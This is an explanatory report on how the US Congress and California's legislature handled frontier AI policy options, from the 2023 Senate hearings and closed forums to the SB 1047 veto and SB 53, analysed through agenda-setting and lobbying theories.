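# How democratic legislatures deliberate about advanced AI, and which policy options they consider

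## How policy options reach a legislature, and the options for advanced AI

Advanced AI, or frontier AI, means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. In the 2020s, elected legislatures began to hold hearings on these models, debate them and, in some places, pass laws about them and the companies that build them, called frontier developers. The US Congress, the California legislature, the European Parliament, South Korea's National Assembly and the parliaments of Canada and the United Kingdom have taken up the subject. Policy options are the distinct measures a legislature could take, and they range from mild ones, such as making a developer publish a safety plan, to drastic ones, such as forbidding anyone to build superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human ability across all domains.

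US federal and state legislators have introduced hundreds of AI bills in the last few years but have no standard method for comparing them, according to *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026). Hundreds of bills may contain many different policy options or repeat the same few. Procedure partly determines which options are introduced and who introduces them.

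### From text to law

Bills follow much the same route everywhere. After a bill is introduced, a committee studies it, often hears witnesses, and proposes changes. The full chamber then votes, and if there is a second chamber, the bill goes through a similar process there. Countries differ mainly in who may introduce a bill and who controls the timetable.

In the US Congress, only a member can introduce a bill, even if someone else wrote it. Introducing a bill takes little effort, and members introduce thousands in each two-year Congress. A committee's chair largely decides which bills get a hearing and a markup, the session at which the committee amends a bill and votes on it. Most bills get neither a hearing nor a markup. Majority leaders control the floor schedule, and in the Senate most bills need 60 of 100 votes to end debate. Both chambers must pass identical text, and the president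 may still veto the bill. Because most bills fail, members often try to attach a measure to a large bill that Congress has to pass anyway, such as the annual defense bill. California's legislature follows a similar process, but with a governor instead of a president and no 60-vote requirement.

In the UK and Canada, the government normally has the support of the lower house and controls most of its time. Ministers introduce most of the bills that become law. Ordinary members can introduce bills too, but these rarely pass without the government's help. They can fairly easily question ministers or secure a debate. Committees usually take up a bill after the chamber has approved it in principle, so they are better placed to change details than to add a new purpose. South Korea falls between the two systems because it has a president and a single chamber, and either the government or any ten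 members may introduce a bill.

With few exceptions, only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose EU laws. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of member states' ministers, can each amend a proposal, but they must agree on one text. They usually do so in closed negotiations with the Commission. A member of the Parliament who wants a new option therefore generally has to fit it into a Commission proposal.

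### Why some options never arrive

Legislative procedure explains how bills fail, but it explains less about why some measures are never drafted. The American political scientist Schattschneider (1957), in *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope*, called the definition of alternatives "the supreme instrument of power". Unlike college debaters, politicians seldom agree on the question in advance, because the choice of question determines who sides with whom. Schattschneider (1960), *The Displacement of Conflicts*, a chapter of the book *The Semi-Sovereign People*, illustrates this with a diagram in which dividing the same electorate along different lines produces different majorities. A larger, unrelated conflict is therefore a greater threat to a cause than its declared opponents are.

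A proposal for compulsory testing of advanced models can fail without being put to a vote, even if most members of a chamber would support it. If the debate turns to whether the states or the federal government should regulate, or to how to stay ahead of China, some of those members will side with the opponents of testing. Schattschneider's view suggests that arguments about AI will shift in this way, and it would be worth asking each time who gained from the shift. Schattschneider also noted that a conflict can be suppressed by leaving it without a place to be debated, or without a public agency that has power to act. Where no agency can refuse permission for an AI model, a member who wants licensing must first propose one that can, and so must also argue about budgets and jurisdiction. These ideas are hard to test. In the 1957 address, Schattschneider offered them as a way of looking at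 politics and said that such a thing cannot be proved.

Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz tried to make the idea more usable. In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), they criticized measuring power only by who wins open decisions. Robert Dahl's study of New Haven, Connecticut, had judged a citizens' commission virtually powerless because it neither initiated nor vetoed the mayor's proposals. Bachrach and Baratz replied that the same record would fit a commission so powerful that the mayor sent it nothing it might object to. In *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), they defined nondecision-making as what happens when dominant values, accepted rules and existing power relations keep a grievance from becoming an issue that calls for a decision. This differs from deciding not to act. A committee that votes down a licensing bill has made a decision, but if members favor licensing and never draft a bill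 because they expect ridicule or a wasted year, researchers have no vote to study.

Bachrach and Baratz answered the objection that nobody can observe a non-event by arguing that an observer can still see the grievance and the forces that hold it down. Their example was a study of a small town where school administrators had real complaints but kept quiet because they knew that rural values prevailed and that the town settled its business unanimously. For AI, the idea suggests that the most stringent options will appear more in speeches, petitions and private remarks than in bill text. It also suggests that if one of these options gets onto the agenda, opponents who had not needed to do anything will start to fight it openly. The answer only partly meets the objection, because an option that hardly anyone wants will also be missing from the statute book. Absence alone is therefore no evidence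 of suppression, and a researcher has to find the people who wanted the option and what stopped them.

### Where the drafted ones come from

Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) examines where policy options come from. It draws on interviews with more than 240 people involved in US federal policy, mostly in health and transport (Mucciaroni, *The garbage can model and the study of the policy-making process*). Kingdon described agenda setting, the process that decides which problems and options get a legislature's attention, as three largely separate streams: problems, policies and politics. Specialists propose, criticize and recombine policies for years in what Kingdon called a "policy primeval soup". The politics stream consists of elections, public mood and pressure from organized groups. An option gets its chance when the three streams meet in a brief "policy window".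 As Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) explains, a crisis can open a window, and so can policy entrepreneurs, who spend years on a proposal and watch for the right moment.

In Kingdon's account, solutions often come before the problems they end up attached to. He borrowed this idea from an older theory of organizations, which described "solutions looking for issues to which they might be the answer". After a serious AI accident, legislators would therefore probably use whatever draft text already existed, even if it fitted the accident badly. Much of that text would probably copy arrangements from aviation, medicines or finance, because recombining old ideas is quicker than inventing new ones. However, Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress in *Multiple streams analysis* that attention to a problem can rise sharply while policy stays the same until policymakers are both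 willing and able to solve it.

Kingdon's scheme is very popular, but it may fit too many cases. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, found 334 articles from 2014 to 2022 that applied it, and they acknowledge the criticism that such studies often fail to define or measure its main terms. In hindsight, almost any new law looks like three streams meeting. The claim that they met is easier to test if one checks dates, especially whether the law's text existed before the event that made it popular.

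Somebody also has to pay for the years of drafting. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) proposes that lobbyists give free research, drafting and political intelligence to allied legislators who are short of time, which it calls a legislative subsidy. This would explain why lobbyists spend most of their effort on legislators who already agree with them, which makes little sense if lobbying is vote buying or persuasion. The sums also look too small for vote buying. One of the more careful studies the paper reviews, of votes on farm bills, implied that farm groups had bought votes for an extra $180 in 1985 and $130 in 1990.

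In Hall and Deardorff's model, a legislator divides a limited stock of time and staff between one issue and all the others. A lobbyist adds to that stock without changing the legislator's preferences. The effect depends on the form the help takes. Suppose an office has 100 staff hours a month and its member always gives a fifth of the available hours to AI. If a lobbyist hands over 20 hours of finished work on AI, the office in effect has 120 hours, and AI gets only 24 of them because staff can shift to other issues. If the lobbyist instead matches every hour the office spends on AI, the staff contribute their usual 20, the lobbyist adds 20, and AI gets 40. A member more willing to give up work on other issues for work on AI would respond to the matching offer by moving more staff to AI. Hall and Deardorff think real lobbying resembles a matching grant, because an office has to assign its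 own staff to make use of the help.

Several of their predictions bear on AI. They imply that outside groups will bring their drafts to members who are already worried about AI, or already opposed to regulating it, and seldom to the undecided. Committee chairs and majority leaders should get the most help, since an hour of work has more effect in their offices. Groups with no campaign money should also gain access if they have expertise to offer, and AI is among the subjects on which small staffs need it most. An option whose backer has a large staff should become bill text sooner than an equally popular option whose backer does not. The theory was developed from the study of Congress, where each member has a staff and can introduce bills. It probably applies less well in Britain or Canada, where the office worth helping is often a ministry. It also has not displaced rival theories. Serlin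 and You (2026) observe that most accounts of trade politics, the standard setting for studies of lobbying, still leave the lobbying process vague or treat it as an exchange of favors, even though a large body of evidence does not fit that view well.

The theories can explain the same fact differently. Suppose members keep calling for a halt to AI development but no bill follows. Bachrach and Baratz would ask whether members feared the reaction, Kingdon whether specialists had yet to work out a proposal, and Hall and Deardorff whether members lacked a group with lawyers available to help them. If a finished draft existed and no member would sponsor it, the second and third explanations would be much weaker.

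### The options

Eight of the options for advanced AI form a rough scale, from the mildest to the most stringent.

| Option | What the law would do |
|---|---|
| Published safety plans | Make developers publish how they assess and limit severe risks, and hold them to it |
| Incident reporting and whistleblower protection | Make developers report serious failures to a public body, and bar them from punishing staff who report dangers |
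| Independent evaluation | Require an outside body to test a developer's models or audit its safety practices |
| Licensing | Forbid training or releasing a model without government approval |
| Power to halt a model | Let officials order a developer to stop training a model or withdraw it |
| Pacing limits | Cap how fast AI capabilities, or the inputs to AI research, may grow |
| Development pause | Stop all work on more capable systems for a time |
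| Ban on superintelligence | Forbid anyone to build AI that surpasses human ability across all domains |

The further down the table an option is, the more say the state has in the decision to build. Under the first three rules, developers still make that decision, but with more scrutiny. Licensing and halting powers give officials a say over a particular model, and the last three options restrict the whole field. The order is debatable. A halting power that officials never use may constrain developers less than a demanding audit, and a ban on superintelligence could allow next year's products, which a pause would stop.

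A rule's effect also depends heavily on whom it covers. Many proposals apply only to AI models trained with more than a set amount of computation. This compute threshold is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. A legislature can remove most of a proposal's effect by raising the threshold, even if it leaves the duties it imposes unchanged.

Four more options do not fit on the scale. Liability makes developers pay for harm their systems cause. It needs no regulator, and it can be trivial or severe depending on the terms. Public investment or ownership puts government money into safety research, testing or computing power, or gives the government a stake in the companies. Carvão and colleagues distinguish policies that restrict an activity from policies that enable one, and investment is an enabling policy. An international agreement commits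 governments to common rules, which could be any of those in the table. Under preemption, a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter, with or without setting a national standard in their place. A state-law moratorium is a temporary federal ban on states making or enforcing AI laws; despite the name, it does not pause AI development.

### Counting options, and judging the talk

A policy option can reach four stages in a legislature. It is voiced when someone proposes it in a debate or hearing. It is drafted when it appears as legal text in a bill, an amendment or a discussion draft, which is text published for comment before anyone formally introduces it. The third stage is a vote, in committee or on the floor, and the fourth is enactment. The breadth of a legislature's deliberation is the number of distinct options that reach each stage.

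In a hypothetical legislature, members introduce twelve AI bills in one session. Seven would require published safety plans and differ only in the threshold and the size of the fine. Three would require incident reports, and two would require both. In speeches, members also ask for licensing, liability and a development pause, but nobody drafts bills for them. A committee merges the twelve bills into one, and the first chamber passes it. The second chamber removes incident reporting, the first accepts the change, and the bill becomes law.

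| Option | Voiced | Drafted | Put to a vote | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plans | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reporting | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Licensing | Yes | No | No | No |
| Liability | Yes | No | No | No |
| Development pause | Yes | No | No | No |
| **Number of options** | **5** | **2** | **2** | **1** |

A legislature with twelve bills that cover only two of the five options would appear more active in a count of bills than a neighboring legislature with a single bill covering all five. But the neighboring legislature would have considered more options at every stage after the first.

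The measure gives one backbencher's remark the same weight as a campaign by fifty members, and it treats a weak version of an option like a strong one. Comparing countries at the drafting stage also requires care, since a bill that takes an American member an afternoon to draft may take a British minister a year. But the measure picks up differences between bills that share a goal and have no option in common, which a comparison by purpose would miss. The instrument that Carvão and colleagues built compares texts by purpose, scoring how strongly each one leans toward each of five goals, including national security and civil rights.

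Breadth is also separate from the quality of deliberation, since members can discuss many options poorly or one option well. The best-known measure of quality is the Discourse Quality Index, which Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues (2003), in *Measuring Political Deliberation*, derived from Jürgen Habermas's theory that valid norms emerge from reasoned argument among everyone they affect. Coders examine each speech separately for a demand, which is a proposal about what the legislature should or should not do. They then score the speech in seven categories: whether the speaker could speak without interruption; how complete the reasons are; whether the speaker appeals to a group's interest or to the common good; respect for the groups a policy would help; respect for other people's demands; respect for counterarguments; and willingness to seek a compromise.

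The score for reasons runs from 0 to 3. A member who says only that developers must report incidents gets a 0. A member who adds that the public is worried gets a 1, for giving a reason without connecting it to the demand. A member who explains that reports would let a regulator warn other companies before the same fault recurs gets a 2, and one who makes two such complete arguments gets a 3. The index does not measure sincerity, which Habermas also required, because coders cannot see what a speaker really wants.

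Steenbergen and colleagues tried the index on a debate in the British House of Commons, and Lord and Tamvaki, in *The politics of justification?*, applied a revised version to the European Parliament. The index can rank one debate above another, but Bächtiger and Lindell quote the political theorist John Dryzek's caution that it is "just a comparative measure", and researchers have not agreed on a score that separates good deliberation from bad.

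## The US Senate's hearings and closed forums, 2023–2024

The US Congress began to pay sustained attention to advanced AI in 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. A subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held public hearings, which led to a proposal for licensing AI models. Meanwhile, the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat, invited executives, researchers and campaigners to private meetings. These led to a policy roadmap that did not include licensing.

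### The "Oversight of AI" hearings

The Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law held six hearings called "Oversight of AI" between May 2023 and September 2024. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired them, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was the senior Republican. The first three dealt with general rules for AI, and the others covered journalism, election deepfakes and the views of industry insiders. The first hearing drew 13 senators, including four who did not sit on the subcommittee, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Senate Hearing 118-037*.

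That first hearing produced several options in one morning. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he would create a federal agency that could grant and revoke licenses for any AI effort above a certain level of capability, according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, wanted a safety review before wide release, like the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) review of medicines. *Some quotes from Tuesday’s Senate hearing on AI* records that he also asked for a monitoring agency with power to recall products, and for money for safety research. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. The law firm Pillsbury reported that four senators, including the Republican Lindsey Graham,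 supported the idea of a federal AI agency. It also noted calls for an international regulator modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Most of these ideas were borrowed from older industries, as Kingdon would have expected.

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied all six hearings, at which 21 people gave 15 hours of testimony. Leach wanted to know which beliefs about AI the witnesses and senators shared, and whom those beliefs helped. The study draws on the political theorist Steven Lukes, who went further than Bachrach and Baratz and argued that power can also work by shaping what people believe is in their interest. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interest they represented, then coded the testimony for recurring themes in passages of one to six lines.

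Leach argues that industry witnesses promoted three beliefs about AI and that senators took them up. The first is that AI will bring enormous benefits, such as cures for cancer, which makes present harms seem acceptable. The second is that AI is inevitable, so laws to limit its spread would be futile. The third, which Leach calls AI nationalism, is that American companies are building AI that carries American values, in a contest with China that the US might lose if it regulates heavily.

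The argument depends partly on who testified, and the paper's figures on this do not agree. In the text, industry representatives are "ten of sixteen participants", but the appendix lists 21 witnesses. Eight of these are labelled only as technology industry. Three more, including Marcus and the Montreal researcher Yoshua Bengio, have an industry label alongside another one, and two others are former industry people. Industry therefore accounted for 8, 11 or 13 of the 21 witnesses (38, 52 or 62 percent), depending on the definition, and only the broadest definition comes close to the ratio in the text.

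The recount does not refute Leach's point, because industry was better represented at the three hearings on general rules, which mattered most for advanced AI. Five of the nine witnesses at those hearings had only an industry label, and two more had a mixed one. Nobody on the full list spoke for a labor union. However, a label is a poor guide to opinion. Bengio, whom the appendix counts as partly industry, had signed the open letter of March 2023 that asked AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months.

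The quotations may show only that senators agreed with industry, not that industry influenced them, and some of the dates are evidence against influence. Leach quotes an NVIDIA executive, William Dally, saying that the AI genie was out of the bottle, and then quotes Senator Cory Booker using the same image. But Booker spoke at the first hearing, in May 2023, and Dally at the third, in September. Leach also writes that senators took up the theme of rivalry with China after industry had laid it out, but Senator Chris Coons raised it at the first hearing, and the main industry quotation on China comes from the fifth.

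The evidence of influence is better for claims about AI's benefits. Altman told the first hearing that AI might one day help to cure cancer and address climate change, but that current systems could not. At the second hearing, Blumenthal mentioned both among AI's "enormously productive uses", without Altman's caveat. Altman may have influenced him, though both hopes were already common. Leach gives representative examples but no counts, so it is hard to tell how often senators echoed a witness and how often they said what they already thought. A stronger test would compare what the same senators said about AI before and after the hearings.

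Leach's most important example for policy is Blumenthal's answer to those who wanted to pause development: "I don't think it's going to happen." Blumenthal compared the AI boom to a gold rush with few law enforcers. Leach concludes that neither Altman nor Blumenthal was willing to consider rules that would slow development or limit the companies' power. This conclusion goes too far. Leach does not discuss licensing, but Altman had asked for licenses that an agency could revoke, and Blumenthal proposed a licensing system about six weeks after the gold-rush remark.

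Leach has a point about a pause, though. Two of the three witnesses at that hearing, Bengio and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, had signed the pause letter. Blumenthal predicted that a pause would fail, but did not argue that it was a bad idea. A chair who makes that prediction has little reason to draft a bill, which is close to what Bachrach and Baratz meant by a nondecision.

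### The Blumenthal–Hawley licensing framework

Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework for AI legislation in early September 2023. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) listed the framework's five parts as a licensing regime run by an independent oversight body, legal accountability for harms, national security and international competition, transparency, and protection for consumers and children.

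Licensing, the most far-reaching part of the framework, would apply to companies developing "sophisticated general purpose AI models (e.g. GPT-4)" or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, as quoted in DailyAI's *Senators propose licensing for powerful or “high risk” AI models* (2023). The oversight body could audit companies that applied for a license. Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI* explains that people harmed by AI could sue, and that the senators wanted to make clear that Section 230, which shields websites from liability for what their users post, does not protect AI companies. The framework also called for limits on AI exports to adversaries.

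The framework therefore covered licensing, independent evaluation and liability. It would regulate some models regardless of their use, an approach Altman and Marcus had supported and IBM had opposed. Its similarity to Altman's testimony is better evidence that a witness supplied an idea than any of the shared phrases in Leach's study. However, Altman was not the only possible source, since CSET's executive director told a House committee in June 2023 that the country might need a new body to license AI software.

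The senators had left the hardest drafting for later. They gave GPT-4 as an example rather than a threshold, so a company could not have worked out from it whether its next model needed a license. They also put general-purpose models and facial recognition under one system, although the two pose different problems. A technically simple face-matching program can still lead to a wrongful arrest, whereas a very capable general model is worrying partly because nobody knows in advance what people will do with it. An agency would probably need separate tests and different staff for each.

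Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. Licensing had so far been proposed in a framework but not drafted as a bill. A year later, AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, still listed the framework as proposed and not enacted in its entry *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*. The two senators' bill of September 2025, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), instead proposed an evaluation program at the Department of Energy.

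### Schumer's closed forums

Schumer thought ordinary hearings, which revolve around senators' questions, would not work for AI. He wanted experts to talk to one another while senators and their staffs "just listen", VentureBeat reported. He hosted nine AI Insight Forums between September 13 and December 6, 2023, with Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young and Democrat Martin Heinrich. After an opening session, the forums covered innovation, the workforce, high-impact uses, elections, privacy and liability, transparency and copyright, catastrophic risk, and national security.

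Lazzaro (2023), in *2023's most pleasant surprise*, put the number of guests at 165. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, which hosted the forums, listed 174 attendances by 169 people, five of whom came twice, in the appendix to *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The nine extra attendances are from the opening forum, for which the group seems to have also listed colleagues of the main guests, such as Nick Clegg alongside Mark Zuckerberg of Meta.

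Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, sorted the first 108 guests by sector, with 44 from industry, nearly 40 from civil society (including think tanks and labor unions) and 14 from universities. This was a wider mix than at Blumenthal's hearings, but it varied a lot between forums. More than 65 senators attended the opening forum, where around 60 percent of the guests came from well-known technology companies. Five of the 15 guests at the workforce forum led or represented unions. The guests at the national security forum came largely from technology and defense companies, but also included two civil liberties groups and one union.

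The hosts closed the forums to the press and public so that guests would speak candidly and challenge each other. Mike Capps, a software executive who took part in the seventh, told Lazzaro that the senators who came wanted to learn and that nobody was seeking a television clip. Critics replied that the public could not judge advice without hearing it. Senator Elizabeth Warren called closed sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent". Senators also could not ask questions at the opening forum. Some also objected to the guest list. More than 70 artists who use generative AI wrote to Schumer asking to be heard, Axios (2023) reported. Schumer answered that the group was balanced and included people from labor, civil rights and academia.

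Schumer's office published guests' written statements, but there is no public record of the discussion itself, which closing the doors was supposed to improve. Nobody can therefore score it with the Discourse Quality Index or check whether an argument changed anyone's mind. Young said he was "frankly a little surprised" by how little disagreement there had been, and Capps saw contention among the panelists but none among the senators. These accounts are weak evidence of consensus, since the format gave senators few occasions to disagree.

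At the sixth forum, the senators asked who should be liable if an AI product does harm, since one company may supply the training data, another build the model and a third sell an application that runs on it. According to Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, most guests thought whoever was best placed to prevent the harm should be liable. They disagreed about whether Section 230 should protect generative AI.

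The eighth forum, on "doomsday scenarios", was the most directly about advanced AI. Schumer first asked each of the 17 guests to state, in 30 seconds or less, their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to a catastrophe from artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risk of losing control of AI, gave a double-digit number. Russell rejected the question, arguing that the outcome depends on what people decide and shouldn't be forecast like the weather. He told Miller that the guests who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in AI. This is one guest's recollection and can't be checked without a transcript.

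The guests spent the first hour on risks and the second on solutions, and some wanted more time for solutions. The discussion included regulatory bodies and risk thresholds. Miller does not list a development pause among the issues discussed, although Russell and Bengio both attended. Besides the four hosts, Miller recorded only two senators attending any part of the session.

The emphasis changed at that afternoon's forum on national security, where Schumer mentioned China, its government or its investors eight times in opening remarks of about 450 words. He put the first questions to Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Schmidt and most of the industry guests asked for more government funding. The union leader Matthew Biggs objected to spending billions without strict oversight. The question had become how to stay ahead, the kind of shift Schattschneider described, and companies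 that wanted federal money and contracts were well placed to answer it.

### What the roadmap kept

In December 2023 Schumer still spoke of "bipartisan, comprehensive legislation". By May 2024 he had dropped the idea of one large plan and expected separate committees to write separate bills. On May 15 the four hosts published their conclusions in a 31-page roadmap. The lawyers Fechner, Shapanka and Klein (2024) observed in *Bipartisan Senate AI Roadmap Released* that the roadmap did not "propose or even contemplate a comprehensive AI law".

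The senators' firmest recommendation was to raise federal spending on non-defense AI innovation to at least $32 billion a year as soon as possible. They took the figure from the 2021 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Schmidt had chaired. According to the hosts, every guest at the second forum endorsed the commission's spending levels. This fits Kingdon's account well, since the solution was at least two years old when the new wave of concern about AI gave it another chance of being adopted.

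The language on safeguards was much looser. The senators encouraged companies not to release systems that fail to meet industry standards. They asked committees to consider rules based on what a model can do, and to work out when testing before release should be compulsory. They also wanted committees to define AGI, estimate how likely and how dangerous it is, and base a policy on the answers. *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024) sorts the roadmap's contents into funding, new legislation and further study. The only legislation it lists under "safeguarding against AI risks" is for research and development.

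| Option | Who raised it in 2023 | Roadmap of May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Public investment | Marcus, for safety research; industry guests at the forums | Recommended, at $32 billion a year or more |
| International agreement | Supporters of a body like the atomic energy agency | Recommended in general terms: give agencies authority to negotiate with allies |
| Independent evaluation | Blumenthal and Hawley, through audits; some forum guests | Deferred: decide when testing before release should be required |
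| Liability | Blumenthal and Hawley; guests at the sixth forum | Deferred: consider whether new standards are needed |
| Licensing | Altman, Marcus, Blumenthal and Hawley | Omitted |
| Power to halt a model | Marcus, through product recalls | Omitted |
| Development pause | Signatories of the March 2023 letter | Omitted |

Incident reporting and whistleblower protection, two of the milder options, did little better. The closest item to incident reporting was a request to explore whether companies and the government needed a center for sharing information about AI risks. Whistleblower protection was absent, as was preemption of state laws.

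One explanation for this pattern is that the senators set out to identify "areas of consensus" in the roadmap, which allowed anyone with enough standing in the room to keep an option out by objecting to it. Funding stayed in because hardly anyone invited would lose by it. When Schumer asked the guests at the opening forum whether government should regulate AI, they all raised their hands, but they disagreed about whether that required a new agency, and a licensing system needs an agency of some kind. Seeking consensus was not unreasonable in a chamber where most bills need 60 votes, but it meant that the choice of guests helped decide what counted as consensus. Because the forums were closed, the public cannot see who objected to what.

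Reactions followed similar lines. Lawfare reported that IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, a guest at the opening forum, praised the roadmap. The privacy professionals' association IAPP found "minimal calls for explicit guardrails". The Future of Life Institute, the campaign group behind the pause letter, responded by calling for measures including licenses for the most advanced systems and compulsory audits by independent bodies with power to block a release. The roadmap included none of these measures, although the forums' hosts had met at least one supporter of them, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, who was a guest at the second forum.

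### The House report and what became law

In December 2024, a bipartisan House task force led by two Californians, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Ted Lieu, published a report with 89 recommendations. Its members favored an incremental approach in which existing agencies would regulate AI in their own sectors, with more federal work on standards and evaluation. They saw too little evidence of danger to justify restricting open models, which anyone can download. They did not recommend a licensing system or a pause. Unlike the Senate group, they directly addressed federal preemption of state AI laws, but they deferred the decision and asked for a study of existing federal and state rules on AI.

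Very little of this became law. Schumer had made elections an early priority, but Congress did not pass Senator Amy Klobuchar's bills on AI in political advertising before the 2024 vote. It also did not approve the roadmap's emergency funding for AI before its term ended in January 2025. The clearest success, the Take It Down Act of May 2025, dealt with a subject some way from advanced AI. It made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. The roadmap had supported considering legislation on such images. As of August 2025, no comprehensive federal AI law had passed, according to an update to *Group of U.S. Senators Unveils Comprehensive Policy Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence* (Werner, 2024).

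Altman, who had been the industry's best-known supporter of licensing, had by then stopped backing it. In May 2025 he appeared before the Senate Commerce Committee with Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reported that both men, who had testified to Blumenthal's subcommittee in 2023, now urged senators to take a hands-off approach to AI.

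## California's frontier AI bills, from SB 1047 to SB 27

While Congress produced frameworks and reports, the California legislature voted on bills. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters in the state, so California's rules affect most of the leading American developers. Legislators passed a demanding bill in 2024, which the governor vetoed, and a milder one in 2025, which he signed. In December 2026 they introduced bills that go well beyond both.

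### SB 1047 and its sponsors

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill (SB) 1047 in February 2024. In California, a bill's sponsor is an outside group that asks a member to carry the bill and usually helps to draft and promote it. A California Senate committee analysis lists three co-sponsors for SB 1047: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI; Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy; and Encode Justice, which began as a youth organization. Because committee analyses name the sponsors, some of the help that Hall and Deardorff call a legislative subsidy is easier to see in California's legislature than in Congress.

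SB 1047 applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and more than $100 million to train, a threshold that few if any models met at the time. Before training one, a developer had to write a safety plan and make sure it could shut the model down completely. The shutdown requirement covered only copies under the developer's control, because nobody can shut down copies that other people have downloaded. It also let the developer decide when to shut a model down, so it was weaker than giving the state the power to do so.

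The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as an attack that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. It would have required incident reports and outside audits, protected whistleblowers, let the attorney general sue, and started work on CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers.

### Letters, amendments and a veto

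The state Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 on May 21, 2024. In June, the Assembly's privacy committee strengthened it in some respects. The committee's analysis lists amendments that required third-party audits starting in 2028 and, starting in 2027, let a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, update the definition of a covered model. The analysis also refers to AI systems escaping control and "potentially resulting in human extinction", which is stronger language than any official report from Congress used in 2024.

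Google and Meta wrote to oppose the bill that month. On July 23, Anthropic wrote that it would support the bill only if legislators amended it. The company wanted the state to punish developers whose carelessness led to a catastrophe, instead of enforcing detailed rules before any harm occurred. It also wanted legislators to remove the new regulator from the bill.

The Assembly's appropriations committee made many of these changes on August 15. It removed the Frontier Model Division, replaced criminal penalties for false statements with civil ones, and restricted the attorney general's power to seek penalties before harm occurred. Developers would have to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. The bill kept a board that, according to the bill-tracking service LegiPlex, would have approved yearly regulations on which models the law covered. The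 amendments brought the first audits forward to 2026.

Anthropic's influence on SB 1047 is much easier to show than industry's influence at Blumenthal's hearings. The company made specific written requests, the committee granted many of them within 23 days, and Wiener acknowledged that the amendments were meant to meet its concerns. Anthropic did not get everything it wanted, since the attorney general could still go to court over an imminent threat. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom on August 21 that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI wrote in opposition the same day, arguing that Congress should regulate frontier AI and that the bill would drive talent out of California. Elon Musk, owner of the AI company xAI, announced his support for the bill a few days later.

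The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 on August 28, and the Senate accepted the amended text by 30 to 9 the next day. Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in risky settings. He also wanted rules "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", as quoted in a later Assembly committee analysis. Overriding a veto requires two-thirds of each chamber. The Senate vote had met that threshold, but the Assembly vote was six short, and California legislators had not overridden a governor since about 1980.

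Newsom's objections do not explain the veto very well, because SB 53, which he signed exactly a year later, also covered only very large models and ignored how people used them. The bills differed more in what they required of developers.

### How a working group reset the options

Newsom had asked a group of experts to propose a better approach. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, led the group. Their final report, in June 2025, favored published safety information, independent assessment, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. It did not endorse any particular bill, and it left out SB 1047's release restrictions and shutdown requirement.

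Wiener had started 2025 with a modest bill, SB 53, which kept only the whistleblower protections and CalCompute from SB 1047. On July 9 he expanded it to follow the report's recommendations. His *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* presents the new text as an application of the group's "trust, but verify" approach. Following them helped him politically, because Newsom would have found it awkward to veto his own experts' advice. But it also let the governor's choice of experts narrow the bill before legislators had debated it, which is the kind of power Schattschneider described.

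The legislature then removed most of the verification requirements from SB 53. The bill had passed the Assembly's privacy committee 10–0 with a requirement for independent audits from 2030. By September, it no longer included the audits or the attorney general's power to adjust its definitions by regulation, according to a second California Assembly committee analysis, which cites "opposition concerns" as the reason.

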